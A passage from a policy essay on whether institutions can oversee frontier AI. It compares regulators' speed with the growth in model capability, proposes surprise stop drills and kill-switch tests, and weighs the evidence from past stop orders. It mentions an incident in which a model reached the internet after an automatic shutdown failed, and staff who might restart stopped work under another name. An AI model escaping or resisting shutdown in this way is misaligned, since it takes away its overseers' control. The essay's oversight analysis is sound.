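| From Altman's pledge of embedded evaluators to OpenAI's agreements with assessors | 65 days | 1.45 times | 1.24 times |
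| From the attack on Hugging Face to the European Commission's questions in November | 118 days | 1.96 times | 1.47 times |
| From Illinois's law to its first required audits | 18 months | about 23 times | about 6 times |

A reasonable rule is that an overseer should get from the first warning to a binding decision within one doubling, so that the system it decides about still resembles the one it examined. At the faster rate, the Commission took almost one doubling to send its questions. Its officials would then have had to read the answers, reach a decision and defend it against the companies' lawyers.

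The measure is rough. The task length at which a model succeeds half the time doesn't show what it can do reliably, and most jobs require a higher success rate. The tests mostly use well-specified tasks with a clear right answer, often in software, unlike running a company or persuading a parliament. METR's finding in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier also concerned well-specified tasks. As models improve, researchers run short of tasks long enough to test them, so the most recent figures are the least certain.

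A 23-fold increase in task length does not imply a 23-fold increase in danger. A model that works for a month without help could be harmless if people can monitor it, and one that works for an hour could seriously damage a power grid. The trend might also slow before the audits begin. Auditors will have better AI tools by then, but they will have to decide how far to trust tools made by the companies they are auditing.

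The calculation does show that a rule written for particular models will be out of date by the time anyone applies it. Legislators can deal with this by giving a regulator a general power now and letting it set the technical details later, as they did with aircraft. The regulator can then act within days, even though the law took years to pass. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX under powers that Congress had granted decades before.

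### Could anyone ever pass?

Some people will object that no institution could meet all eight tests, so the list amounts to a permanent ban on superintelligence. Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and because people would lose its benefits. A test that nobody can pass would also give governments and companies no reason to try.

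But institutions in other fields pass most of these tests. A bank supervisor gets banks' internal information, employs people who understand it, closes banks over their owners' objections and remains in place afterward. Aviation regulators act within days, and their decisions have some effect across borders because most countries follow one another's groundings of dangerous aircraft. These institutions don't prevent every failure, and an overseer of AI wouldn't need to do so to pass the tests.

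The standard also depends on the capability in question. A regulator could pass seven tests for the next model within a few years if a legislature gave it the power, the money and enough engineers. It could then allow that model and keep working on the requirements for a more capable one. OpenAI's thresholds and Amodei's waiting periods both work in steps like this, and would let development continue as fast as oversight improves.

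The objection is strongest against reach, since no country can pass that test alone. Under a strict reading, any government could keep the world unready by refusing to take part, which is the best reason to treat reach as a matter of degree. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the developers near the frontier even if other countries stayed out.

Perhaps nobody could pass the competence test for a true superintelligence, because no person or group could tell whether its plans were safe. The fault would then lie with the plan to build it, and making the test easier would not make the system safer.

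### Passing on paper

A more serious objection is that an institution can meet every formal requirement and still fail. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who wrote and checked the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for decades. They treated the work as paperwork and missed the design flaws that probably caused the fire.

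OpenAI had a similar but milder experience when it let some of its staff use a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. Those tests covered what the company already knew to look for. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added more monitoring before it restored limited use.

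Assessments of readiness should give less credit for documents and more for rehearsed and real uses of the power to stop. American nuclear plants must have written security plans, but the regulator also stages mock attacks on each plant at least once every three years, and a plant with an excellent plan can still fail if its guards are badly trained.

An overseer of AI could do something similar. It could order a training run to stop, without warning, and measure how long the model kept working. It could also check whether staff started the same work again under another name, then refuse permission to restart for a few days and see who called to complain. OpenAI says its new Control Room can cut off a model within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent test results and no figures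 on how often it has used the system. A surprise drill would supply both. It should also find faults before a real emergency, such as the one in September, when OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed to start after a model reached the internet.

A rehearsed stop tests equipment and procedures much better than it tests motives. Everyone in a drill knows that work will soon resume, so nobody threatens to resign and no investor calls the board. Only a real stop shows whether an order to stop will hold when people have something to lose.

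Each real stop so far has tested part of this. OpenAI's safety committee delayed two models without resistance, and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two, though on doubtful legal authority. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would start training its next model in January instead of November, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. That is a larger sacrifice than a two-week pause, but the company made the decision itself, so it is evidence about Anthropic's managers and not about anyone's power to overrule them.

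Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Shares move for many reasons, and these had been trading for less than two weeks, so the rise is only weak evidence that a delay need not destroy the wealth of the employees whose support an overseer needs. Investors might react differently to an indefinite halt imposed by an outsider.

A few successful stop orders are weak evidence that the next one will hold. If two out of two hold, an observer can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 78 percent. That limit falls to about 26 percent after ten orders without a failure, and to about 10 percent after 30. These limits apply only if later orders resemble the earlier ones, so a record of orders that everyone welcomed would not show how often an order would fail when the chief executive wants to defeat it.

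Overseers could gather better evidence before a crisis by using their power on small matters and publishing what happened. OpenAI's committee, for example, could delay a release for a week while its own engineers repeated one of the company's tests. The published record would give the date of the order, what the company had wanted to do, when the work stopped and who allowed it to resume. If managers fought the delay, the committee and the public would find out while people could still control the model.
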